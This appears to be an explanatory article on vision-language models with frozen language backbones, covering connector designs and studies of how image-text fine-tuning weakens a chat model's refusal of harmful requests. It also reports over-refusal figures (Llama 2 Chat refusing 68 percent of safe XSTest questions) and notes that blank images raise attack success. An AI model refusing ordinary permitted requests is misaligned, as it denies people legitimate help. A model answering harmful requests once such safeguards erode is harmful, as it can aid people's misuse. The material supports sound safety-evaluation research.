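# Frozen language models in vision-language systems: what freezing does to refusal and to visual ability

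## What is a frozen language backbone, and why might it matter for safety?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a fuse box and ask which switch has tripped. Most such models have three parts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the two interact.

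The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, often one for each small square patch of the image. The connector passes those vectors to the language model in a form it can use. In the simplest designs, the connector is a projector, a small trained network that maps each image vector into the space where the language model represents words. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, are placed in the input sequence with the words of the user's question. The language backbone, a language model pretrained on text, processes the whole sequence and produces the answer.

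*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that learning a mapping between two pretrained models often takes less computation than training text and image encoders from scratch. Builders therefore usually start with a pretrained backbone and have to decide what to do with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the backbone is frozen, its weights stay the same throughout training, though the error signal still passes back through them to reach the connector. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the backbone on image-text data. Partial methods fall between the two. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, trains small added matrices that alter the effect of the original weights.

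Freezing is appealing for safety because many language backbones are chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, and a builder who leaves the weights unchanged cannot have trained the refusal away. Freezing also preserves the model's behaviour on text if the connector only adds image tokens and the user sends no image. The backbone then receives the same input as the original chat model and produces matching output, provided the prompt format and sampling settings are also the same. Freezing does not guarantee that the model will behave the same way when the user sends an image, because the backbone never encountered image tokens while it was learning to refuse.

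### How a chat model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues any text, whatever the subject. Developers add refusal later by training the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. They often then train it further towards answers that people prefer. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which appears in much of this research, went through both steps with data specific to safety.

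A small amount of training data can make a chat model refuse more harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models extra safety training, using either roughly 10,000 harmful prompts paired with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o or only 256 safety examples. The original models answered 6 to 7 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test, and after either kind of training they answered none.

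Safety training leaves the model's knowledge of harmful subjects in place. Guo and colleagues describe it as routing, in which the training connects the pretrained model's existing internal representations of harmful content to a refusal instead of an answer.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of lost refusal is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful or non-refusing answer}}{\text{all harmful requests in the test}}$$

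Lower is safer. The word "attack" can mislead, since in many tests the request is a plain question with no trick in it.

A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest, a common test for this, contains safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama 2 Chat refused 68 percent of these safe questions in tests by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024, *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*).

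In an invented example, a tester gives a chat model 100 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The model answers 10 of the harmful requests, an attack success rate of 10 percent, and refuses 20 of the harmless ones, an over-refusal rate of 40 percent. After training on images, the same model answers 40 harmful requests and refuses 5 harmless ones, so its attack success rate rises to 40 percent and its over-refusal rate falls to 10 percent. The lower over-refusal rate is an improvement for the user with the Python question, but both rates may have changed because the model now refuses less of everything.

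The 40 percent also depends on how the replies are scored. One method searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and counts any reply without them as a successful attack. Another gives the reply to a second model, which judges whether the content is harmful. If perhaps 15 of the 40 replies in the example are vague, garbled or off the subject, the phrase search still gives 40 percent, while the judge gives 25. The phrase search also makes the opposite error when a reply apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, because it counts that reply as a refusal. Images widen the gap between the two methods, because a model may ignore the request and describe the picture, which the phrase search counts as a successful attack even though the reply is harmless.

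Studies use both methods, sometimes together. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of replies without a refusal phrase, along with a harm score from 1 to 5 assigned by a language model. Lee and colleagues use a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, for harmful requests and a keyword search for over-refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) counts only the answers that GPT-4 gives the worst score, 5, whereas Guo and colleagues count every answer that GPT-4o mini marks as unsafe. Because the measures differ, it is usually sound to compare results before and after a change within one study, but not to compare percentages from different studies.

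### Why harmless training can weaken refusal

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which means that it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each example answer $y$ more probable given its request $x$. If every example is a harmless question with a helpful answer, the model never gets credit for refusing anything. The weights move, and nothing in the objective holds the refusal behaviour where it was.

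In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, and its rate of clearly harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. Image-text training raised the rate by about the same amount. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that being helpful and being harmless may conflict.

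Guo and colleagues found a far larger effect with far less data. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4 percent after 100 examples, so refusal had not suffered, but it reached 44.8 percent after 5,000. They describe the damage to other abilities as comparatively mild. That is a fair comparison, but the fully fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell substantially, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent.

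The training recipe probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high, batches of 20 examples instead of 128, and five passes over the data instead of one. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the harm worse. Wang and colleagues, in their own setting, describe the effect of ordinary harmless data as "comparatively modest". Training on harmless data can weaken refusal, but the size of the effect differs between studies.

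The lost refusal seems to be overridden rather than erased. Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see whether it leaned towards words that open a refusal or words that open an answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal words scored higher near the output. After 100 harmless examples, their score still climbed from layer to layer, but the score for answering words climbed earlier and higher. The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut it from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one model and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another. The researchers also copied the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the damaged one, which recovered 96.9 percent of the lean towards refusal. This last result is weaker evidence, because the final layer's state almost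 completely determines the next word.

Researchers do not agree on why refusal is so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, that refusal depends on a sparse set of weights, and that models tend to revert towards their pretrained state. Other researchers attribute the fragility to particular training examples whose updates conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 examples that conflicted least, and the attack success rate still reached 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random examples. Any good explanation also has to account for how quickly refusal can collapse. According to evidence gathered in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), it can happen within five training steps, whereas random interference between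 tasks should cause a slow decline.

For a builder considering freezing, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because in all of these accounts the harm comes from changes to the backbone's weights, and freezing prevents those changes.

### The early frozen models had other aims

Researchers originally froze language models for other reasons. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind described Frozen, an early system in which they trained an image encoder to feed a language model whose weights stayed fixed. They had much less captioned-image data than the text used to train the language model, and they found that fine-tuning the language model on it hurt generalisation. On a standard set of questions about images, the frozen version scored 29.5 percent without any examples and the fine-tuned version scored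 24.0 percent. Freezing also made the system modular, since a builder could use an existing language model.

DeepMind's next system, Flamingo, also kept its language model frozen. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) found that training the language model as well lowered their smallest model's overall score from 70.7 to 62.7. They attributed the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the same reason for freezing and added that it reduces the computation needed for training. Its method trained 188 million parameters, compared with 10.2 billion for the largest Flamingo, and a single machine with 16 graphics processors could train its largest model in under nine days.

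These language models may have had no refusal to preserve, since none of the three papers describes a backbone with refusal training. Frozen used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Flamingo used Chinchilla, a pretrained text model. BLIP-2 used two families of models: OPT, which had only unsupervised training, and FlanT5, which had learned to follow instructions but not necessarily to refuse them. Alayrac and colleagues and Li and colleagues warn that their systems carry over the language model's risks, including offensive language and leaks of private information. The early results are good evidence that freezing can protect what a language model has learned, but they do not include a test of refusal.

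### LLaVA and the arrival of chat backbones

The safety question arose once builders began to use chat models as backbones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential early example, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They chose Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, as its backbone because it followed instructions better than any other publicly available model. They do not discuss whether Vicuna refused harmful requests. Llama 2 Chat was explicitly trained for safety and refuses more of these requests, so it gives later researchers a clearer baseline for measuring any loss of refusal.

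LLaVA is trained in two stages, and the language model is frozen only in the first. In that stage the vision encoder is also frozen, and training changes only the projector, a single matrix $W$ that turns the image features $Z$ into image tokens $H = WZ$. The training data are 595,000 captioned images. The model receives an image and a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusts $W$ until the frozen language model assigns high probability to the caption. The projector therefore learns to produce vectors that the language model can already use.

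In the second stage, the vision encoder stays frozen, but training now updates both the language model and the projector. This stage, called visual instruction tuning, uses images paired with instructions and model answers. Liu and colleagues trained on 158,000 conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions, going through them three times. GPT-4 wrote the text from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. No step in the process adds refusals. It therefore resembles the harmless fine-tuning that weakened refusal in text-only models, but with many more examples than the 100 that were enough to do so in Guo and colleagues' work.

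A builder can keep the backbone frozen by stopping after the first stage or by training only the projector on the instruction data. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes that covers LLaVA, reports that training the projector alone was enough for the chat demonstration, though it took longer. But chatting about a photograph is a fairly easy test, and most of the field chose to train the backbone too. Lee and colleagues recount that early models with frozen backbones kept their language skills but struggled to reach the best results on images, so later builders unfroze part or all of the backbone.

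Before deciding whether to freeze a chat backbone, a builder therefore needs to find out how much of its refusal behavior the model keeps with and without freezing, and how much visual ability the system loses if the model is frozen.

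## How does a model learn to see while its language weights stay fixed?

Developers connect images to a frozen language model in three main ways. They place image tokens in the input sequence, insert new layers through which the model reads image vectors, or add separate weights that operate only when there is an image. In every case, training updates only the new parts, using gradients that pass through the frozen model.

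### How the training signal passes through frozen weights

To make the caption of a training photograph more probable, the training software computes gradients, working backwards from the output towards the input. The gradients show how a slight change to each number in the system would change the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises.

If $\phi$ stands for the weights of the connector and $Z$ for the image tokens that it produces, the gradient has two factors:

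$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\cdot\frac{\partial Z}{\partial \phi}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial Z$ shows how the image tokens would have to change to make the caption more probable. To compute it, the training software works back through every layer of the backbone, using the backbone's weights. It then adjusts only $\phi$. In Frozen, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained even the image encoder from scratch this way.

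Freezing the backbone saves only part of the computation, because the backbone comes after the connector and gradients must still pass through it. They don't have to pass through a frozen vision encoder, which comes before the connector. Freezing the backbone saves the work of computing and storing updates for its own weights. In tests of the smallest Flamingo by Alayrac and colleagues, a training step took 1.74 seconds with the language model frozen and 2.42 seconds without.

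If a builder switches off gradients through the backbone altogether, instead of only blocking updates to its weights, the connector gets no training signal. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model whose first training stage freezes both the encoder and the backbone but still passes gradients through the backbone. Before the main run, its developers checked which weights training could change and compared the model's responses to the original image with its responses to a replacement. The comparison matters because a good language model can write plausible captions without using the image, so a falling loss does not prove that the connector works.

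### Image tokens in the input sequence

The simplest designs treat the image as extra input:

$$p(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = f([Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

Here $f$ is the frozen backbone, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the list of vectors that the backbone's embedding table assigns to the tokens of the question (words or parts of words), and the square brackets join the two lists into one sequence. $Z$ now stands for the finished image tokens, which the LLaVA formula above called $H$. Strictly, the backbone produces the answer $a$ one token at a time, and each new token joins the end of the sequence before the backbone predicts the next:

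$$p(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_i f([Z; \mathrm{emb}(q); \mathrm{emb}(a_{<i})])_{a_i}$$

Training changes only the network that produces $Z$. If there is no image, $Z$ is empty and the formula describes the original language model.

This works because the backbone is a transformer, which processes sequences of vectors. Its embedding table converts words into vectors, but the model can also process vectors that match no word in the table. Prefix tuning had already used this property. It trains a few vectors, the same for every input, that are placed before the text to steer a fixed language model towards one task. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe Frozen as an extension of prefix tuning in which the vectors depend on the image.

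Frozen's encoder summarises each image in a single vector, which a linear layer turns into image tokens. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried one, two and four tokens per image, and two worked best. They trained the encoder on about three million captioned images, with one image per caption. The trained system can still accept several images mixed with text, partly because its language model encodes the relative positions of tokens and does not need the image to come first.

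LLaVA keeps much more spatial detail because its vision encoder supplies a separate vector for each patch of the image. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which uses larger images and replaces the single projection matrix with two layers. The encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, so the backbone receives 576 image tokens with each question (*Imp*, 2024).

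LLaVA's first stage, the only one with a frozen backbone, trains the projector as "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM", in the words of Liu and colleagues. The image tokens a projector produces need not resemble word tokens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which reports on small vision adapters for very large text-only models, found that the adapter's output enters the frozen model nearly orthogonal to the text tokens, meaning that the image tokens point in directions the text tokens hardly use. The two kinds of token merge gradually as they pass through the layers.

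#### BLIP-2 and its learned queries

BLIP-2 compresses the image before the backbone receives it. Its connector is a query transformer, or Q-Former, which Li and colleagues built around 32 learned vectors called queries. The queries start out the same for every image and pass through a series of transformer blocks. In each block, the queries collect information from one another through attention, which weights each vector by its relevance. In every second block, they also collect information from the image features. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors whatever the image's resolution, and a linear layer converts them to the width of the backbone's embeddings.

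CLIP's ViT-L/14, one of the encoders that Li and colleagues used, produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, about an eleventh of the size. The backbone receives only the image information that passes through this bottleneck, but it also has far fewer image tokens to process.

The Q-Former learns in two stages, the first without the language model. In that stage, it learns to match images with their captions, to judge whether an image and a text belong together, and to write captions. When it writes a caption, its text side can't access the image features directly, so the queries have to carry all the visual information the caption needs. In the second stage, Li and colleagues attach the frozen language model and train the Q-Former to produce image tokens that the language model can use to generate the right text.

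Skipping the first stage gave much worse results on questions about images. With OPT as the backbone, performance deteriorated sharply as training continued. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but OPT's weights were fixed, so the damage must have been in the connector.

#### MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP

Two systems from 2023 attached the Q-Former to Vicuna, the chat model that LLaVA used. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept Vicuna and BLIP-2's trained encoder and Q-Former frozen. They trained only a linear layer between the Q-Former and Vicuna, using about five million image-text pairs. Training took ten hours on four graphics processors.

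The resulting model often repeated itself, broke off mid-sentence or wrote irrelevant text, although Vicuna writes fluently by itself. In a check of 100 images, it failed on 35 percent of detailed descriptions and 32 percent of poems. Zhu and colleagues then trained it for another seven minutes on about 3,500 cleaned image descriptions, formatted as Vicuna conversations, and the failure rates fell to 2 and 1 percent. They attribute the original problem to the short captions, whose style differs from the way modern chat models write. The projector had apparently learned to produce image tokens that led Vicuna to write poorly, and further training of the same layer corrected this.

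*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the opposite approach and trained the Q-Former while keeping the encoder and the backbone frozen. It also gave the Q-Former the text of the user's instruction. In BLIP-2's standard form, the image tokens are the same whether the user asks about a car's colour or its licence plate number. In InstructBLIP, the queries can interact with the instruction before they collect information from the image, so the 32 vectors can differ from question to question. Removing this feature from a version with a FlanT5 backbone lowered its score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 70.4 to 63.4 percent.

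The frozen language model still receives information about the task only through its input. Liu and colleagues point out that, during InstructBLIP's training, the Q-Former's tokens even had to control whether the model gave a long or short answer, and they doubt the Q-Former has enough capacity to do this properly.

Researchers disagree about how complex the connector should be. Zhu and colleagues found that removing the Q-Former and projecting the encoder's output directly made little difference, while using three linear layers or also training the Q-Former made the results worse. Liu and colleagues found that two layers worked better than one in LLaVA, but they were also training the backbone. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement, since a larger connector has more weights to fit and Zhu and colleagues limit their conclusion to their small training set.

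### Gated cross-attention

In Flamingo, by contrast, the input sequence contains the text and a marker for the position of each image, but no image tokens. The image vectors enter through new layers that Alayrac and colleagues inserted between the frozen layers of the language model.

A module called the Perceiver Resampler first reduces the encoder's output to 64 vectors. Like the Q-Former, it uses a fixed set of learned queries, so the number of vectors does not depend on the size of the image or the length of a video. Each new layer then performs cross-attention, in which every text position compares itself with the image vectors and takes a weighted average of what they contain. A learned gate scales the result before the layer adds it to the text vectors:

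$$y = x + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot\text{CrossAttention}(x, v)$$

Here $x$ is the list of text vectors that would normally go straight to the next frozen layer, $v$ is the list of image vectors, and $\alpha$ is a single learned number. The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and $\tanh(0) = 0$. Because $\alpha$ starts at zero, $y = x$ when training begins, so the next frozen layer receives the same input as in the original language model, even though the new cross-attention weights are still random.

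The gate can nevertheless start to learn immediately. The derivative of the output with respect to the gate's parameter is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha} = \left(1 - \tanh^2(\alpha)\right)\cdot\text{CrossAttention}(x, v),$$

and at $\alpha = 0$ this is simply the output of the cross-attention, which is generally not zero. The first training step therefore moves $\alpha$. The cross-attention weights receive a gradient multiplied by $\tanh(\alpha)$, so they get no signal at the first step and begin to change once the gate has moved. When $\alpha$ reaches 0.1, for example, the layer adds about a tenth of the cross-attention output to the text vectors.

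Starting from an intact language model appears to help. Without the gate, the overall score of the smallest Flamingo fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became unstable. But the gate guarantees unchanged behaviour only at the start of training. Alayrac and colleagues found that the gate's values grew quickly in every layer during training and tended to be larger in deeper layers. The finished model processes a request with an image quite differently from the original language model.

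When a request has no image, the software has to skip Flamingo's added layers completely to reproduce the original model's behaviour. After each cross-attention step, Flamingo has a feed-forward step, also new and gated, which transforms each text vector separately. This step can run without an image, and its gate also moves away from zero during training, so leaving it in would change the model's output.

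The inserted layers seem to be necessary. When Alayrac and colleagues instead placed new layers after the language model's output, the overall score fell to 63.1. However, inserting a new layer before every fourth frozen layer, rather than before every one, made training 66 percent faster and lowered the score only to 68.8.

#### Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaMA-Adapter

Meta later used cross-attention on a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an image adapter with a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model. Meta released a version of this design as Llama 3.2 Vision. Meta trained the adapter and the image encoder but left the language model's weights fixed, so that developers could use the new model for text in place of Llama 3.1. Unlike Flamingo's language model, this one was a chat model with refusal training, which makes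 the design directly relevant to safety. The public implementation includes gates that start at zero, and it skips the cross-attention layers when a request has no image.

*LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) combines a method similar to prefix tuning with a gate that starts at zero. It inserts learned prompt vectors into several layers of a frozen LLaMA model and adds image information to them. The gate controls how strongly the prompts affect the text. In the paper's image experiments, training changes only a small projection network and the gated attention, while LLaMA and the image encoder stay frozen.

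### Separate weights for images

Designs that place image tokens in the input push them through layers that learned to process words. The developers of CogVLM, a 2023 model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, considered this too shallow a way of combining the two. They gave each layer of the backbone a second set of weights for image tokens, which they called a visual expert. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$, the layer computes

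$$\begin{cases} W_{\text{image}}\,h_i & \text{if position } i \text{ holds an image token,} \\ W_{\text{text}}\,h_i & \text{if position } i \text{ holds a text token.} \end{cases}$$

A visual expert is a second set of weights in a layer, used only for image positions. It includes the matrices that prepare vectors for attention and the feed-forward part of the layer. These weights start as copies of the text weights, and training then changes the copies. Text and image positions still attend to each other, so the answer can draw on the picture. The model needs much more memory to hold both sets of weights, but each position uses only one set, so computation per token hardly increases. A request without an image never uses the visual expert.

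CogVLM shows why each stage of training is worth checking separately. Its developers froze the original language weights during pretraining on images. But in the recipe they first published for the chat version, the final fine-tuning stage also updated the language model, at a tenth of the learning rate of the other weights. That recipe therefore didn't preserve the text model exactly, although the architecture would have allowed it.

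Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, from 2025, kept its language model frozen throughout the multimodal training. It uses LoRA to add a pair of small matrices to each of the selected weight matrices in the backbone:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

Training changes $A$ and $B$ but leaves the original matrix $W$ fixed. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, so together they contain only about 131,000 weights. The software uses the vision matrices only when a request includes an image.

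Phi-4-multimodal's added matrices affect more of the request than CogVLM's visual expert does. When an image is present, they apply to every token in the sequence, including the words of the user's question. The stored weights $W$ don't change, but the layers apply $W + BA$ to the question. A harmful request therefore goes through a modified language model if it comes with a photograph, and through the original model otherwise. In CogVLM with frozen text weights, the words would go through the original matrices in both cases, although attention to the image tokens could still change the result.

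### How many weights does training change?

The LLaVA-1.5 projector is small enough to count by hand. Its encoder produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna uses vectors of 4,096. The first layer of the projector converts from one width to the other, and the second keeps the width at 4,096:

$$1{,}024 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 20{,}971{,}520$$

The layers also add 8,192 bias terms to their outputs, which brings the total to about 21 million. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes that there is a function called GELU between the two layers, but it has no weights to train. The same 21 million weights are applied to each of the 576 patches, so a finer grid would not make the projector larger.

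The projector is about 0.3 percent of the size of the backbone. At two bytes per weight, the projector takes up roughly 42 megabytes and the backbone 14 gigabytes. A builder who stopped after the first stage could distribute the projector as a small add-on for anyone who already had Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 goes on to train the backbone in a second stage. On eight graphics processors, the first stage took about 6 hours and the second about 20.

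Other designs train far more weights. The table compares the backbone's size with the number of weights trained while the backbone is frozen.

| System | Frozen backbone | What training changes | Trained weights | Relative to backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* | 743 billion | Adapter | about 50 million | 0.007% |
| LLaVA-1.5, first stage | 7 billion | Projector | 21 million | 0.3% |
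| Frozen | 7 billion | Vision encoder | 40 million | 0.6% |
| BLIP-2 with its largest FlanT5 | 11 billion | Q-Former and linear layer | 108 million | 1% |
| Flamingo-80B | 70 billion | Resampler and gated layers | 10.2 billion | 15% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 3.8 billion | Vision encoder, projector and vision LoRA | 0.8 billion | 21% |
| Llama 3 405B with image adapter | 405 billion | Cross-attention layers, not counting the image encoder | about 100 billion | 25% |
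| CogVLM-17B, pretraining | 7 billion | Mainly the visual expert | 6.5 billion | 93% |
| Flamingo-3B | 1.4 billion | Resampler and gated layers | 1.4 billion | 100% |

The figure for BLIP-2 is lower than the 188 million weights that Li and colleagues give for the complete Q-Former. They list 103 to 108 million trainable weights for the versions with a language model attached, presumably because these versions no longer need the parts of the Q-Former that process text.

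A system with a frozen backbone can still require training many new weights. Flamingo-3B gained as many new weights as its language model already had, and the cross-attention layers for the largest Llama 3 are bigger than most complete language models. Inserted layers and separate image weights also change the computation inside the backbone, while a projector can only change its input. This gives the larger designs more ways to learn about images, but makes it less certain that they will treat an image request as the original chat model would treat the same request in text.

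### When "frozen" has exceptions

The label "frozen" often applies to only one part of the system or one stage of training. When Li and colleagues adapted BLIP-2 to tasks such as captioning, they kept the language model frozen but trained the image encoder, which raised the number of trainable weights to more than a billion. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant of MiniGPT-4 that used LoRA on Vicuna, its language model, so readers cannot tell from a system's name alone whether its language model was frozen.

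Small parts of an otherwise frozen backbone can also be trained. Flamingo adds a token to the language model's vocabulary to mark the end of the text that belongs with an image. The original model has no useful embedding for this token because it was never trained on it, so Alayrac and colleagues train one.

*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), an open reproduction of Flamingo, shows that such a detail can matter. Its models use two special tokens, one marking the position of an image and the other the end of the associated text. In most versions, the embeddings of these two tokens were trained while all other text embeddings stayed frozen. In the two 4-billion-parameter versions, the researchers also froze the two new embeddings at their random starting values because of technical problems with training across many processors. These versions often did worse than the smaller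 3-billion-parameter ones.

The two groups also had different language models, so Gao and colleagues ran a separate test with a very small one, OPT-125M. With trainable embeddings for the two tokens and no worked examples in the prompt, the system scored 17.6 percent on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images. With the embeddings frozen, it scored 5.5 percent. The gap was 12.1 points with no examples, 14.8 with four and 9.9 with eight. Each token's embedding in OPT-125M has 768 numbers, so the difference came from training just 1,536 numbers.

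This model was tiny, had only a third of the usual training, and scored poorly in both conditions, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger systems. The test also used new tokens with random embeddings, so it gives no reason to unfreeze embeddings the language model has already learned.

Training the two new embeddings should have little effect on ordinary text requests, which do not contain the special tokens. The model may still not match the original exactly. If it can output a new token, that token takes some of the probability that previously went to the others, unless the software blocks it.

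## How much refusal of text requests survives, with freezing and with fine-tuning?

If the backbone is frozen and a request contains no image, all of the refusal survives, because the vision-language model carries out the same computation as the original chat model. Full fine-tuning and LoRA do not guarantee this. In published comparisons, image-text training raised the attack success rate on text requests by anywhere from under 2 to 47 percentage points, depending on the backbone, the training data and whether the requests were plain or disguised.

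### Why a frozen backbone gives the same reply

Suppose a user sends a question $q$ and no image. In a design that places image tokens in the input sequence, the list $Z$ is then empty, so the frozen backbone $f$ computes the probabilities of the first token of its reply from

$$f([Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)]) = f(\mathrm{emb}(q)).$$

The original chat model computes the right-hand side. The embedding table must be frozen along with the rest of the backbone, as it is in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, because otherwise $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ would change.

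Because the two models assign equal probabilities, they produce the same first token if the software always takes the most probable one. Both then add that token to the sequence and start the next step from identical inputs, and so on to the end of the reply. The frozen model therefore refuses exactly the text requests that the original chat model refuses, so their attack success rates are equal. If the software samples tokens at random, the replies can differ, but only as two runs of the original chat model can differ.

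With cross-attention, the same reasoning works layer by layer. Let $F_\ell$ be a frozen layer and let $G_\ell$ stand for everything that the builder inserted before it, including the gated feed-forward step:

$$h_{\ell+1} = F_\ell\big(h_\ell + G_\ell(h_\ell, v)\big)$$

Without an image, there are no image vectors $v$ and the software skips $G_\ell$, so $h_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(h_\ell)$. The first layer receives the same text vectors as in the original model, so every layer produces the same output as before. This is true however far training has moved the gates from zero, because the skipped layers never run.

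A frozen backbone also keeps the original model's faults on text requests. It makes the same needless refusals, and any text prompt that gets a harmful answer from the original gets the same answer from the vision-language model.

### What has to stay the same

The backbone must receive the same text in both systems. Chat software wraps each request in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and often adds a system prompt, a standing instruction before the conversation. If the vision-language model uses a different template or system prompt, the frozen weights process a different input, and the model may answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

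The input must also contain no image tokens, which rules out even a blank image. A projector turns a white square into image tokens just as it does a photograph, and a Q-Former always produces its 32 vectors. Software that fills an empty image slot with a blank picture therefore changes the input, and the effect can be large. *VLM-Guard* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone is fine-tuned, had an attack success rate of 15 percent on text alone and 34 percent when the same requests came with a blank image.

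A blank image can also make a model stricter. In tests of Alibaba's Qwen models, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that a blank image lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.7 to 85.2 percent but raised that of Qwen3-VL-2B from 85.6 to 95.6 percent. Researchers who use a blank image as a stand-in for text-only input are therefore not measuring refusal of text-only requests. Similarly, a follow-up question without a picture is not a text-only request if a photograph from an earlier turn is still in the model's input.

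With LoRA added, the model no longer processes text requests exactly as the original language model did, unless the software switches LoRA off for text, as Phi-4-multimodal's does. Later training of the backbone also removes the guarantee that the two match, whether the original developer does the training, as in CogVLM's first published chat recipe, or a customer does it to adapt the finished model.

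#### A test down to the last bit

Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, checked this kind of equality exactly. They started from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and added support for audio and then thermal images. After each of the model's 28 layers, they attached a small trained network with an on-off switch. If the layer's output is $h$ and the network computes $A(h)$, the next layer receives $h + A(h)$ with the switch on and $h$ with it off.

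The audio switch is on only when the input contains audio. The software sets it, so training cannot change it, unlike Flamingo's gate, which is a learned number. When the switch is off, the code returns the frozen layer's output without running the adapter. Tonmoy and colleagues chose this over multiplying the adapter's output by zero, which would still add operations and might cause floating-point errors.

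They then ran the same text, image and video inputs through the original model and through the model with both adapters attached. Every output number was identical. To check that the adapters could change the output, they also switched on the thermal one for a thermal image, and the output differed from the frozen model's by up to 0.10.

Even with the same weights, two runs produce bit-for-bit identical outputs only if they also use the same numerical precision, low-level processor routines and grouping of requests into batches. Otherwise, rounding can change the last digits of the output. In a chat model, that could change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and therefore the rest of the reply. The original chat model is just as sensitive to rounding, so these differences give no reason to expect less refusal on average.

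The search model writes no replies, so Tonmoy and colleagues had no refusals to count. Their result is still relevant to chat models, because whether a model refuses depends entirely on its output numbers and the decoding rule. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that include the new modality. When a sequence contains audio, the adapter also changes how the model processes the text tokens.

Tonmoy and colleagues write that Flamingo's design matches the original model only at the start of training, because the gates move away from zero for every input. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) write in *NVLM*, a report on NVIDIA's vision-language models, that the gates can be turned off for text, and that this guarantees text performance will not degrade. Both claims can be right, because the outcome depends on whether the software skips every inserted layer for text.

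#### Can Llama 3.2 Vision replace its text model?

Meta used this argument when it released Llama 3.2 Vision. In its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta calls the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions drop-in replacements for the corresponding Llama 3.1 text models, on the grounds that fixed language weights keep the text-only capabilities intact.

Freezing can preserve refusal only if the language model learned to refuse before its weights were frozen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta first trained the image adapter around the pretrained text model, which had not yet been through chat or refusal training. Before training on conversations about images, Meta replaced those language weights with the instruction-tuned ones and kept the new weights frozen.

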